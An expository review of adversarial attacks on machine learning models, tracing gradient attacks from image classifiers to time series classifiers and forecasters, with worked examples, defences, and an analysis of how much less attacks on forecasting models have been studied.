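# Adversarial attacks on time series forecasting models, and why they are less studied than attacks on classifiers

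## Adversarial examples, classifiers and forecasters

An adversarial attack on a machine learning model is a small, deliberate change to the model's input that makes its output wrong. Researchers first studied these attacks in detail on image classifiers, which name what a picture shows, and found that a change too faint for a person to notice could turn a correct answer into a confident wrong one. Time series models can be attacked in the same way. A time series is a list of values in order of time, such as hourly electricity demand or a daily share price. Models can classify a series, which means assigning the whole series to one of a fixed set of classes, or forecast it, which means predicting the values that come next. Attacks on forecasters came later than attacks on classifiers. Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*,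 still describe research on attacking forecasters as recent and limited compared with the work on images.

### Two tasks on one electricity series

ItalyPowerDemand is a small public dataset of Italian electricity demand, in which each example is one day of 24 hourly readings. The task is to classify each day as falling in October to March or April to September, according to *Provided datasets*, in the documentation of the time series software library aeon. The library's *load_italy_power_demand* page lists 67 days for training a model and 1,029 for testing it.

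A classifier for this task is a function that takes the 24 numbers and returns a probability for each of the two classes. Training adjusts the function's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce a measure of error called the loss. For classifiers the loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right class. Every possible day is a point in a space of 24 dimensions, one for each hour. The classifier divides this space into a winter region and a summer region, separated by a surface called the decision boundary. The closer a day is to this boundary, the smaller the change needed to switch its class, provided the change is in the right direction.

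A forecaster can read the same 24 numbers, but it returns further numbers of the same kind. The stretch of past values that it reads is the input window, of length L, and the stretch of future values that it predicts is the horizon, of length H. With L = 24 and H = 3 the model reads one day and predicts the first three hours of the next. Suppose it predicts 31, 29 and 28 gigawatts, and demand turns out to be 32, 29 and 26. The usual loss is the mean squared error,

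(1/H) · Σ (ŷₕ − yₕ)²

where ŷₕ is the prediction for hour h and yₕ the value that came. Here the errors are −1, 0 and 2, so the loss is (1 + 0 + 4)/3, or about 1.67. There is no decision boundary in this picture. The forecast shifts by degrees as the input shifts, and no particular shift marks the point at which a right answer becomes a wrong one.

Training a forecaster requires no manual labelling, because the target for each input window is the values that follow it in the series. The window slides along the series one step at a time. With a window of L readings and a horizon of H readings, a series of T readings yields T − L − H + 1 pairs of input and target, as Su and colleagues set out. For example, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *ElectricityLoadDiagrams20112014* (2015) holds 140,256 quarter-hourly readings for each of 370 electricity clients. A window of one day (96 readings)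 and a horizon of one hour (4 readings) give 140,157 training pairs per client, and neighbouring windows share all but one of their readings.

### The adversarial example and its budget

An adversarial example is an input that has been slightly altered to make a model's output wrong. It is written x′ = x + δ, where x is the original input and δ is the change, or perturbation. For a classifier, "wrong" is easy to define. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues, 2019) requires that the model assign x′ a different class from x. For a forecaster, Su and colleagues instead look for the perturbation that maximizes the loss.

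"Slightly" needs a number too, and that number is the perturbation budget, ε. The most common form of it is a limit on each single value:

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The symbol on the left stands for the largest absolute change to any one entry of the input. With ε = 0.5 gigawatts, an attacker may raise or lower each of the 24 readings by up to half a gigawatt, and may change all of them at once. The permitted inputs fill a box centred on the original day.

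The budget, ε, is meant to keep the correct answer unchanged. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) repeats the usual example, in which a picture of a panda changes so little that a person still sees the same panda, so any other answer from the network is a mistake. For images, ε is therefore a rough proxy for what the eye can detect. The budget alone does not guarantee that a changed demand record would look just as normal to a grid operator.

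*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes evasion attacks, which alter the input to a trained model, from poisoning attacks, which interfere with training, for instance by adding false records to the training data. Adversarial examples are evasion attacks, so they leave the model's trained parameters unchanged.

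### Discovery in image classifiers

Attackers had fooled simpler models before anyone tried to fool deep neural networks. Vassilev and colleagues point to work from 2004 on linear spam filters. They credit two groups with independently finding, in the same year, that attackers could use gradients to search efficiently for inputs that fool a model. One group was Biggio and colleagues. The other was Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), who named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*.

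Szegedy and colleagues chose an image x and a wrong class l, then looked for the smallest perturbation r that would make the network classify x + r as l. Because the exact problem is hard, they used L-BFGS, a standard optimisation routine, to minimise a weighted sum of the size of r and the network's loss for class l at x + r. They adjusted the weight until the network classified the altered image as l. With this method they made AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, assign the label "ostrich" to pictures it had previously classified correctly. The average distortion over 64 images was about 0.0065, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

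Their comparison with random noise is perhaps more informative. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. It got none right with perturbations of about 0.06 from the optimisation routine, so the direction of the change evidently matters far more than its size.

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples sit in very improbable pockets of the input space, scattered so densely that one lies near almost every image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simpler cause. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who moves every value by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the sum by εmn, where n is the number of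 input values and m is the average absolute size of a weight. For a fixed ε, the effect grows with n. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so 784 changes that are each too small to matter can together change the sum substantially. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough, over short distances, for small changes to add up in the same way.

A forecasting window or a recorded day usually has far fewer values than an image, so by this argument it should be harder to attack. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues found a result consistent with this when they attacked classifiers on 85 time series datasets. ItalyPowerDemand, which has the shortest series at 24 readings each, was the second hardest to attack.

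Linearity may not explain why deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples. Many of these networks are piecewise linear, and the explanation predicts that an image and its adversarial version will lie on the same linear piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this prediction and found that the two inputs lay on different pieces, and that the path between them crossed more boundaries than a path in a random direction. The arithmetic is still exact for linear models, and the attack that Goodfellow and colleagues derived from it works on deep networks even if linearity is not the reason.

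### Three gradient attacks

That attack and its two best-known successors all rely on the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written ∇ₓL, which lists how fast the loss rises as each input value increases. Training uses the gradient with respect to the parameters and moves them to lower the loss, while the attacker holds the parameters fixed and moves the input to raise the loss. Backpropagation computes both gradients efficiently.

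The fast gradient sign method takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

Here f is the model, y is the correct answer, and sign replaces each entry of the gradient with +1, −1 or 0. Every input value with a nonzero gradient therefore moves by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss.

A case with three readings can be worked by hand. Suppose that a classifier sees only the demand at five, six and seven in the evening, scaled to lie roughly between 0 and 1, and computes the score

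s = −x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ − 1

It outputs "winter" if s is positive and "summer" if s is negative, and it converts s to a probability of winter, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). For a winter day with readings (0.2, 0.5, 0.4), the score is 0.2 and p is about 0.55, so the output is narrowly correct. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is −(1 − p) times the weights (−1, 2, 1), or (0.45, −0.90, −0.45), which has signs (+1, −1, −1). With ε = 0.1, the adversarial input is (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), the score falls to −0.2, and the classifier outputs "summer". Each reading changes by only 0.1, but the score changes by 0.4 because all three changes lower it. Of the eight ways to move every reading by exactly 0.1, only this one crosses the boundary (two others stop exactly on it).

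For a linear classifier like this one, the method finds the worst perturbation in the box. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a similar model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and with ε = 0.25 its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. For a deep network the single step is only an approximation, but it is often good enough. With the same ε, a network with an error rate of around 1% on ordinary digits misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial ones, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes. To attack a forecaster, one replaces cross-entropy with squared error and keeps the rest of the formula.

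The weakness of a single step is that the gradient describes the loss only close to x, and in a deep network the best direction may change on the way to the edge of the box. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore took many small steps and computed the gradient afresh at each. Their basic iterative method starts from δ₀ = 0 and repeats

δₖ₊₁ = clip(δₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x + δₖ), y)))

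where α is a step size smaller than ε, and clip cuts back to ε or −ε any entry that has gone past the limit. In the three-reading example, with α = 0.04, the change to the first reading would be 0.04, then 0.08, then 0.12 clipped to 0.10. The result is the same as before, because the gradient of a linear score never changes direction. Extra steps pay only when the model is curved.

Kurakin and colleagues tested both methods on 50,000 photographs from the ImageNet collection and found that the basic iterative method did more damage than the fast method at every budget below 48. The iterative method changed each pixel by 1 per step, on a scale from 0 to 255, and used 20 steps for a budget of 16. The fast method halved the classifier's accuracy even at the smallest budgets, but larger budgets did almost no further damage until ε reached 32. At very large budgets it eventually brought accuracy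 close to zero, but it added so much noise that people could not recognise the pictures either. Kurakin and colleagues also ran the iterative method as a targeted attack, which aims for a chosen wrong class by taking steps that lower the loss for that class. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong answer.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) set the standard form of projected gradient descent, which repeats the step above from a random starting point, with each entry of δ₀ drawn between −ε and ε. Projection moves the perturbed input back to the nearest permitted point, which is the same as clipping when the limit applies to each value separately. Gradient ascent from x itself can stop at a low local maximum of the loss, so the attacker can try several random starts and keep the best result.

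How much better might a still cleverer attack do? Mądry and colleagues started the climb from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The climbs ended in many different places, but the losses there were very similar, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients will do much better than theirs. They also wrote the attack as one half of a larger problem,

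min over θ of the average of ( max over permitted δ of L(f(x + δ), y) )

in which the attacker picks δ to raise the loss and the trainer picks the parameters θ of the model f to lower it again. Their evidence comes from two image datasets and a classification loss, so the conjecture is weaker support for anyone who uses the method to test a forecaster.

### What the attacker knows

All three methods need the gradient, which the attacker can't compute without the model. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and black-box if the attacker knows little or nothing about it and can at most send inputs and read the outputs. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the design of a network but not its parameters. White-box access is a strong assumption, which researchers make mainly to learn how a model performs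 in the worst case.

An attacker who can only query a model can still estimate a gradient, for instance by changing an input value slightly and measuring how much the output changes. If a classifier returns only its final label, the attacker can instead search along the decision boundary. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods of this sort typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries.

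An attacker can instead make adversarial examples against a different model and hope that they also fool the target. This is called transfer, and Szegedy and colleagues had already noticed it. They trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the MNIST training digits and made adversarial examples against one of them. The other network misclassified only 5.9% of these, compared with 2.1% of unaltered digits. When they enlarged the perturbations from about 0.06 to 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, while random noise of that size produced an error rate under 3%. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed transfer to models learning similar weights when trained for the same task, so that a perturbation direction that causes errors in one model tends to cause errors in another.

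Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) used this in a practical attack in *Transferability in Machine Learning*. They sent 800 queries to a classifier hosted by Amazon, trained a simple substitute on its outputs, and built adversarial examples against the substitute. Amazon's classifier misclassified 96.19% of them, and a classifier hosted by Google misclassified 88.94% under the same procedure. Transfer is not always this reliable. In their tests on digits, a decision tree misclassified between 47% and 89% of the adversarial examples, depending on the kind of model they came from, while a deep neural network misclassified between 1% and 38%. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that transfer rates generally range from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models and the dataset. It recommends that an attacker who cannot query the target build the examples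 against several substitutes at once.

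## Attacks on time series classifiers

Image attacks needed almost no change to work on time series classifiers. Image and time series classifiers both learn by minimising cross-entropy, so an attacker can use the gradient of that loss to alter readings just as they would pixels. Successes are equally easy to count, since the predicted class either changes or it doesn't. *Time series adversarial attacks* (Pialla, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) adapts a more elaborate image attack by Carlini and Wagner. It removes the constraint that keeps pixel values between 0 and 1, because a time series has no such fixed range.

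Researchers also had ready-made data in the UCR archive, a public collection of labelled time series datasets named after the University of California, Riverside. The 2015 version has 85 datasets and the 2018 version has 128. They include ItalyPowerDemand and datasets of heartbeats, engine noise and hand gestures. Each dataset is divided into a training set and a test set, so a researcher can train a standard classifier, perturb the test series and report the attack's success rate without collecting or labelling any data.

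Even so, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues found only one earlier attack on time series classification. In 2018, Oregi and colleagues had fooled a nearest neighbour classifier, which gives a new series the class of the most similar known series, on a single simulated dataset, synthetic_control.

### Deep networks on 85 datasets

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues attacked ResNet, a convolutional network that slides short filters along the series, averages their outputs over time and computes class probabilities from the averages. They trained it separately on each of the 85 datasets, then perturbed the test series with the fast gradient sign method and the basic iterative method. They set the perturbation budget to ε = 0.1, following the image work. They made the perturbations without the test labels, which an attacker can do by using the model's own prediction in place of the correct class.

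| Dataset and task | Accuracy loss, fast gradient sign method | Accuracy loss, basic iterative method |
|---|---|---|
| All 85 datasets, on average | 43.2% | 56.89% |
| Beef: pure or adulterated meat | 56.7% | 66.7% |
| FordA: engine fault or none | 57.9% | 70.2% |
| SmallKitchenAppliances: kettle, microwave or toaster | 38.4% | 57% |

Their best-known example uses the Coffee dataset, which contains spectrographs of Arabica and Robusta beans. These are ordered lists of measurements that the archive treats as time series. A small perturbation made ResNet classify a Robusta sample as Arabica, and the fast gradient sign method cut accuracy over the whole test set from 100% to 50%, about the same as guessing between two classes. A seller could use such an attack to pass off Robusta as the more valuable Arabica, but would have to alter the recorded measurements before they reached the classifier.

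A larger perturbation budget ε did not always make an attack more effective. On FordA, the iterative method brought accuracy almost to zero as ε grew, while the fast method stopped fooling the network at larger values. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues explain that the fast method changes every reading by the full ε, whether or not that helps change the predicted class.

Three simulated datasets were among the six hardest to attack with both methods, including synthetic_control, which Oregi and colleagues had used. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues suggest that people designed the classes in these datasets to look different, so a change too small to see may not be enough to turn one class into another. In ItalyPowerDemand, which has short series, the example day they plotted kept its class until ε reached 0.3.

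The perturbed series also reduced the accuracy of a second convolutional network, the Fully Convolutional Network (FCN), by 38.2% with the fast method and 42.8% with the iterative method, so most of the loss of accuracy transferred. The test favoured transfer, however, because both networks had learned from the same training series, whereas Szegedy and colleagues had trained their digit classifiers on separate halves of the data.

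### Attacking a classifier that has no gradient

Gradient attacks can't be used directly on some older methods that researchers still relied on for time series. One combines the nearest neighbour rule with dynamic time warping, a distance that allows for differences in timing. Dynamic time warping matches the points of two series in order, stretching either series where necessary to make the total difference as small as possible. Two days with the same evening peak an hour apart can therefore count as very similar. The classifier copies the label of the nearest training series, so it has no gradient for an attacker to follow.

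Karim, Majumdar and Darabi (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series*, got round this by distillation. They trained a student model on the target's outputs, much as Papernot and colleagues had done. The student was a small neural network, so it had a gradient. In the black-box version of the attack, the student learned only from the target's class labels. In the white-box version, it also learned from class probabilities. For the nearest neighbour classifier, Karim and colleagues computed these probabilities from the distances between the input and the closest training series of each class.

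They then trained a second network, the generator, to turn a series x into an adversarial series x̂. The generator received x together with the student's gradient, and its training minimised

β · (distance from x̂ to x) + (distance from the student's output on x̂ to the desired output)

where β sets how heavily the loss penalises changes to the series. To build the desired output, they took the original class probabilities, raised the target class to 1.5 times the highest of them and rescaled the result to sum to 1. If the original probabilities are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 and the target is the second class, the desired output is about 0.38, 0.57 and 0.05. The other classes keep their order, which lets the generator reach the target class with less distortion than if it had to push every other probability to zero.

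Karim and colleagues tested the method on 42 UCR datasets, mostly sensor and medical recordings, with the nearest neighbour classifier and the FCN as targets. They used the archive's test sets as the attacker's data and split each in half, one half to train the generator and the other to test it on unseen series. They found adversarial examples on all 42 datasets. The white-box attack on the FCN, which needed no student, produced the most. For the nearest neighbour classifier, the white-box and black-box attacks found similar numbers. The trained generator also worked on the unseen half without further training.

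Their counts of adversarial examples depend heavily on the settings. On the Trace dataset, three of the four attacks found none when the target was class 1. With class 2 as the target, the white-box attack on the FCN found 37 and the other three found between one and nine. A low count may therefore reflect a badly chosen target class rather than a robust classifier.

Karim and colleagues also needed labels to count adversarial examples, because they counted one only if the classifier had been right about the unaltered series. Without labels, they would have had to treat the classifier's first answer as correct, and a poor classifier that changes its answer after a slight change to the input would have inflated the count. They noted that labelling a time series can take considerable expertise, while most people can roughly label a photograph. The series in the UCR archive were already labelled.

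### Perturbations that people can see

The borrowed attacks fooled the classifiers, but the changes they made were often visible on a graph. The fast gradient sign method and the iterative method tend to push readings to the limits of the budget, so the perturbation jumps between −ε and +ε when plotted, a pattern Pialla and colleagues describe as a sawtooth. In a photograph, the same jumps disappear among thousands of pixels. *TSFool* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference by changing one pixel of a photograph and one reading of a heartbeat recording by 37.72%, which produces an obvious spike in the recording but a pixel that is hard to find in the photograph.

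Pialla and colleagues replaced the fixed budget with penalties. Their smooth gradient method searches for the perturbation r that minimises

−μ · D(f(x), f(x + r)) + α · ‖r‖₂ + λ · Σ |rᵢ − rᵢ₊₁|

The first term rewards a large difference D between the model's original and new class probabilities. The second penalises the overall size of the perturbation, measured by the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The last penalises jumps in the perturbation between neighbouring readings. For a day of 24 readings, a perturbation that alternates between +0.1 and −0.1 has 23 jumps of 0.2, so the sum in the last term is 4.6. A constant shift of 0.1 has the same overall size, but the sum is zero.

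They tested the method against InceptionTime, a strong convolutional classifier, on the 128 datasets of the larger archive. Overall, it succeeded about as often as the basic iterative method, and on most datasets it needed a smaller perturbation. But the attack succeeded more often without the smoothness term on almost every dataset, apparently because jagged patterns help to fool the network. On the two datasets where they varied λ, a heavier penalty also meant fewer successes.

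It is less clear how much harder smooth perturbations are to detect. Pialla and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish original series from perturbed ones, using equal numbers of each, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The network's accuracy was 61.99% for the basic iterative method and 54.53% for the smooth method. The lower accuracy for the smooth method supports their claim that its perturbations are harder to detect, but the network also did badly on the sawtooth perturbations of the basic iterative method. Their only evidence about whether people can see the difference is a set of plotted examples.

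Pialla and colleagues also questioned the more basic assumption that a perturbed series keeps its true class. A person can confirm that an altered stop sign is still a stop sign, but few people can tell by looking whether an altered sensor recording still belongs to its class. They therefore used a nearest neighbour classifier with dynamic time warping as a check on about twenty datasets. On most of them, it usually gave the perturbed series the same class as the original. On three datasets, it assigned every perturbed series to a single class, and they concluded that the attack had changed the true class there. This check is not very reliable, since Karim and colleagues had found adversarial examples for the same kind of classifier. Still, the doubt applies to any success rate that assumes the true class stays the same after the attack.

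*TSFool*, an attack on recurrent neural networks (which read a series one step at a time), takes this problem into its definition of a good adversarial example. Wang and colleagues compare the altered series with the average series of its original class and with that of the class the model now assigns. They divide each distance by the typical distance of that class's members from their own average, and then take the ratio:

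camouflage coefficient = (scaled distance to the original class) / (scaled distance to the assigned class)

If an altered winter day lies 1.2 typical distances from the average winter day and 1.5 from the average summer day, the coefficient is 1.2/1.5 = 0.8. The day still resembles winter more than summer, even if the model outputs "summer". When the coefficient is above 1, the altered series resembles the new class more closely, so the model's answer is no longer much of a mistake.

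The attack first finds a series that the model misclassifies even though its values resemble those of its true class. It then takes the nearest correctly classified series of that class and moves it towards the misclassified one until the prediction is about to change. Finally, it adds a little random noise to push the series across the decision boundary.

On ten UCR datasets, *TSFool* succeeded 87.76% of the time, with an average coefficient of 0.81. Projected gradient descent succeeded 76.84% of the time with a coefficient of 0.99, and the fast gradient sign method 72.12% of the time with a coefficient of 1.08. By this measure, the average example from the fast method looked more like the wrong class. The comparison favours *TSFool* because Wang and colleagues designed the attack around their own coefficient and applied it only to selected series, while most of the rival attacks perturbed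 the whole test set. They report that an extended version without that selection is still competitive, and that two studies with 65 volunteers support the coefficient as a measure of what people notice.

Later work favoured less smooth perturbations. In *Correlation Analysis of Adversarial Attack in Time Series Classification*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) penalised the low-frequency part of the perturbation, which leaves rapid oscillations. Across 128 datasets and five models, this reduced the average size of successful perturbations by 30% to 44% compared with the same attack without the penalty, and success rates rose very slightly. This fits Pialla and colleagues' finding that jagged perturbations are more effective.

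*Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations* (Gu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) argues that rapid oscillations are also harder to see, because they look like ordinary noise, while a slow change shifts the level of the line. Its attack removes low frequencies from the perturbation and concentrates it on the short stretch of the series that best distinguishes its class. On three datasets and three models, the attack succeeded about as often as earlier ones with perturbations about 17.4% smaller. But the paper measured visibility by distance from the original series and by the strength of the low frequencies, which the method removes by design. Whether people notice a smooth bump or a rapid wobble first probably depends on the series, since a wobble would be conspicuous on a smooth temperature curve but easy to miss in engine noise.

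### Defences and newer attacks

The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the model learns from adversarial examples. Pialla and colleagues used a simple form, generating smooth adversarial examples once and adding them to the training set. The success rate of the smooth attack fell on 122 of the 128 datasets, including 72 where it fell to zero. Because these results are for the same attack that supplied the training examples, they are little evidence of how well the defence works against other attacks.

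Full adversarial training generates new adversarial examples throughout training, which takes considerable computation. Han (2025), in *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification*, proposed random changes to the input as an alternative that needs less computation. The defence averages the outputs of six models. One adds noise to random readings, one sets single readings to zero, one sets whole segments to zero, one adds Gaussian noise, one smooths the series, and one leaves it unchanged. Han argues that random changes help because the attacker computes the gradient for one random version of the input and the model then classifies another, so the perturbation no longer points in exactly the most harmful direction.

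With InceptionTime on the UCR archive, training the ensemble took 29.37% of the time needed for adversarial training based on projected gradient descent. The ensemble's accuracy on unaltered series was 83.9%, compared with 82.3% for the undefended model and 80.7% for the adversarially trained one. Under projected gradient descent attacks, the ensemble scored 55.9%, the undefended model 43.7% and the adversarially trained model 53.8%. Adversarial training did better against the basic iterative method, with 57.7% to the ensemble's 54.3%. The ensemble therefore defends about as well as adversarial training and takes less time to train, but it still loses more than a quarter of its correct answers under attack. Han's six attacks also did not include one that averages the gradient over many random versions at each step, a natural way to attack a randomised defence.

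Most of this work uses series that the archive has already cut to length and labelled. Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, studied a classifier in use at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. It helps operators turn a crystal to the angle at which it steers stray particles out of the Large Hadron Collider's beam. As the crystal turns, the classifier reads a pair of signals from radiation monitors through a sliding window. The study used adversarial attacks to search for the worst plausible case of sensor noise and beam fluctuations, rather than to model a hostile attacker.

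Fink and colleagues allowed two kinds of change: independent noise in each monitor, and a fluctuation shared by both monitors because they respond to the same beam. Before a window reaches the network, it is rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A perturbation added after this step can create an input that no real signal would produce, because the altered window generally no longer has that mean and standard deviation. They therefore built the rescaling into the model as a first layer, so that the gradient reaches the raw signal. Further training on adversarial examples then raised accuracy under attack by up to 18.6% without reducing accuracy on clean data. They also found attacks that caused errors in several consecutive windows, even though overlapping windows had to share the same altered readings. Such a run of errors matters more than a single one because operators look for trends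 across the whole scan.

*Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing* (2026) argues that adding perturbations may not suit every kind of time series, and instead attacks handwriting recordings by temporal editing. It describes attacks on time series as an emerging area compared with attacks on image recognition.

In *GENADA*, Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026) returned to using a trained generator, seven years after Karim and colleagues, to avoid computing gradients repeatedly as an iterative attack does. They train the generator by passing gradients through a fixed copy of the target classifier. Once trained, it produces a perturbation in one pass, without gradients. In another version, the generator learns to copy perturbations from an iterative attack, so its training needs no gradients from the target beyond those the attack used.

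Baronov and colleagues tested *GENADA* on three UCR datasets and three classifiers, including the transformer PatchTST. The generators were faster than the gradient attacks, but an iterative version of the fast gradient sign method still changed more predictions in six of the nine combinations, even though the generators' reported results were the best across several designs. The generators had their largest lead on a household power dataset, where they changed 67.4% of predictions and the iterative attack changed 11.3%. This lead is difficult to interpret because a single gradient step changed 36.1%. The iterative attack should normally do better than one step, so it was probably a weak baseline there. The generated perturbations also sometimes left visible marks.

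All three datasets have only two classes, and the training method depends on this because the generator learns by lowering the classifier's loss for the opposite label. With three or more classes there is no single opposite label, and Baronov and colleagues leave that case for later work.

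## How much less forecasting has been studied

Researchers who attack forecasting models have called the subject neglected since at least 2020, although the gap they describe has changed. In *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning for Multivariate Time Series Regression*, Mode and Hoque (2020) knew of no earlier attack on deep networks that forecast from several series at once. They counted only two earlier attacks on time series models of any kind, by Oregi and colleagues and by Ismail Fawaz and colleagues, both on classifiers.

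In January 2023, *Targeted Attacks on Timeseries Forecasting* (Govindarajulu, Amballa and colleagues, 2023) listed three earlier attacks on forecasters and described the weaknesses of these models as "not extensively explored". It claimed novelty only for targeted attacks, which push the forecast towards an output the attacker has chosen. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* (Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues, 2023) also presented targeted attacks on forecasters as new. Perhaps neither group could have known of the other's work, but the overlap shows that claims of novelty in this area are unreliable.

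In 2025, researchers extended the complaint to new kinds of model and to borrowed attack methods. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, called the robustness of forecasters "underexplored" and tested six foundation models, which are large models trained in advance on many series so that they can forecast a new one without further training. *Fre-CW* (2025) objected that most attacks on forecasters take their design from image attacks. In February 2026, Su and colleagues described the research as limited and objected that existing attacks change the same reading differently in each window that contains it. Two months later, Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026), in *INTARG*, objected that most robustness studies give the attacker the full historical record, while a real attacker would have to act as the data arrive. This last objection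 is to how researchers attack forecasters, and it assumes that a fair number of them already do.

All these statements come from introductions and reviews of related work, where authors have to show that their paper fills a gap. They also tend to mix two comparisons. Most of the authors compare forecasters with image classifiers, and nobody disputes that there is far less work on forecasters. It is less obvious that there is also less work on forecasters than on time series classifiers. Heinrich and colleagues do make this claim, writing that various researchers had studied time series classification while contributions on regression, the prediction of a continuous number, were "relatively limited". *On the Susceptibility and Robustness of Time Series Models* (2023) also sorts earlier papers into classification and regression, and criticises several for ignoring regression and one for ignoring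 classification.

### Counts of papers

The closest thing to an independent count is *Temporal Adversarial Attacks on Time Series and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2026), a survey that narrowed 847 search results to 127 papers published between 2019 and 2025. The largest group, 42 papers, covers time series classification and human activity recognition, which uses motion sensors to tell whether a person is walking, sitting or falling. Another 18 papers cover recognition from WiFi or radar signals, and 15 cover recognition from the positions of people's joints. The rest cover reinforcement learning (23), defences (15), and medical and financial series (14).

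The survey has no category for forecasting, although the word was among its search terms, and it mentions only a few attacks on forecasters in passing. It gives a fair idea of how much work there is on classifiers but is weak evidence of how much there is on forecasters, because it was designed to cover classification, activity recognition and reinforcement learning, and it defines an adversarial example as an input that a classifier gets wrong. It also required each paper to measure attack success, and dropped 28 papers for missing quantitative metrics. This rule may have removed some forecasting papers, which usually report a rise in error instead of a success rate.

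A cruder measure is the number of earlier attacks that recent papers list in their own sections on related work.

| Paper | Date | Attacks on time series classifiers listed | Attacks on forecasters listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode and Hoque | September 2020 | 2 | 0 |
| Govindarajulu and colleagues | January 2023 | 5 | 3 |
| Zhang and colleagues | May 2025 | 5 | 3 |
| Su and colleagues | February 2026 | 0 | 6 |
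| Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues | April 2026 | 1 | 4 |

The lists can't establish that forecasting had overtaken classification by 2026, although they appear to show it. Authors cite work close to their own topic, and the two papers from 2026 had little reason to list attacks on classifiers. The lists also don't track the growth of the field. Zhang and colleagues name no more forecasting attacks than Govindarajulu and colleagues did more than two years earlier, although new ones had appeared in between. One of these was in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2024), which already called attacks on forecasters "a crucial area of research".

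The two lists from 2026 have no papers in common. Su and colleagues name six attacks on forecasters, and Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues name four. If only those ten papers existed, and each group had picked its references at random, the chance of no overlap would be 1 in 210. With 30 papers to choose from, it would be about 39%. Authors don't pick references at random, and Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues worked on household electricity data, so the calculation can't estimate the total number of papers. But it does suggest that the literature is considerably larger than any single list, and that researchers in one part of it often don't cite those in another.

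The lists also contain mistakes. *Fre-CW* includes the smooth perturbations of Pialla and colleagues among attacks on forecasters, although they were designed to fool classifiers. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues present the work of Ismail Fawaz and colleagues as part of the extension of adversarial attacks to forecasting, but that work was also on classifiers. Because the totals are so small, one or two such errors change them noticeably.

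### Forecasting attacks under other names

Much of the missing work is in the literature on electricity grids. Grid operators forecast demand, which they call load, to decide which power stations to run. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* appeared in April 2019, one month after Ismail Fawaz and colleagues published their attack on deep classifiers and 17 months before Mode and Hoque's paper. It contains two black-box attacks, one that learns a substitute model and one that estimates gradients from queries. The attacker needs to alter only the temperatures that the forecaster takes from an online weather service, not the record of past demand. In simulations of the power system, the false forecasts raised operating costs or led to load shedding, in which the operator cuts off some customers to keep the grid stable.

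In May 2019, Liang, He and Chen followed with an attack on the training data in *Poisoning Attack on Load Forecasting*. They derived a closed-form solution for multiple linear regression, a standard method for load forecasts, and also considered neural networks. Mode and Hoque counted two earlier time series attacks but included neither of these papers.

By 2023 there were more attacks on forecasting models. Heinrich and colleagues, who work on energy, cite two earlier attacks on load forecasts, one on solar power forecasts and one on wind power forecasts. Govindarajulu and colleagues listed fewer than four forecasting attacks in total that same year. So attacks on forecasters began at about the same time as attacks on deep time series classifiers, and for the first few years a good part of them concerned electricity.

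Electrical engineers also have an older literature on false data injection, in which an attacker sends false measurements to the grid's control systems. By 2016 it was large enough for a survey, *False Data Injection on State Estimation in Power Systems* (Deng, Xiao and colleagues, 2016). State estimation means working out the present condition of the grid from its meter readings. Operators discard readings that look wrong, but an attacker can choose false readings that pass this check and still shift the estimate by any amount. This resembles an adversarial attack in that the attacker calculates a change to the input and tries to stay unnoticed. But state estimation involves no forecast, so counting this work would make forecasting look far better studied than it is.

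Research on adversarial attacks overlaps with research on false data injection. Mode and Hoque suggest that an attacker would use false data injection to get perturbations into a load forecaster. *Electric load forecasting under False Data Injection Attacks using deep learning* proposes a method for keeping forecasts accurate, from an hour to a week ahead, when attackers have tampered with the data. A search for "adversarial attack" and "time series" could easily miss work like this.

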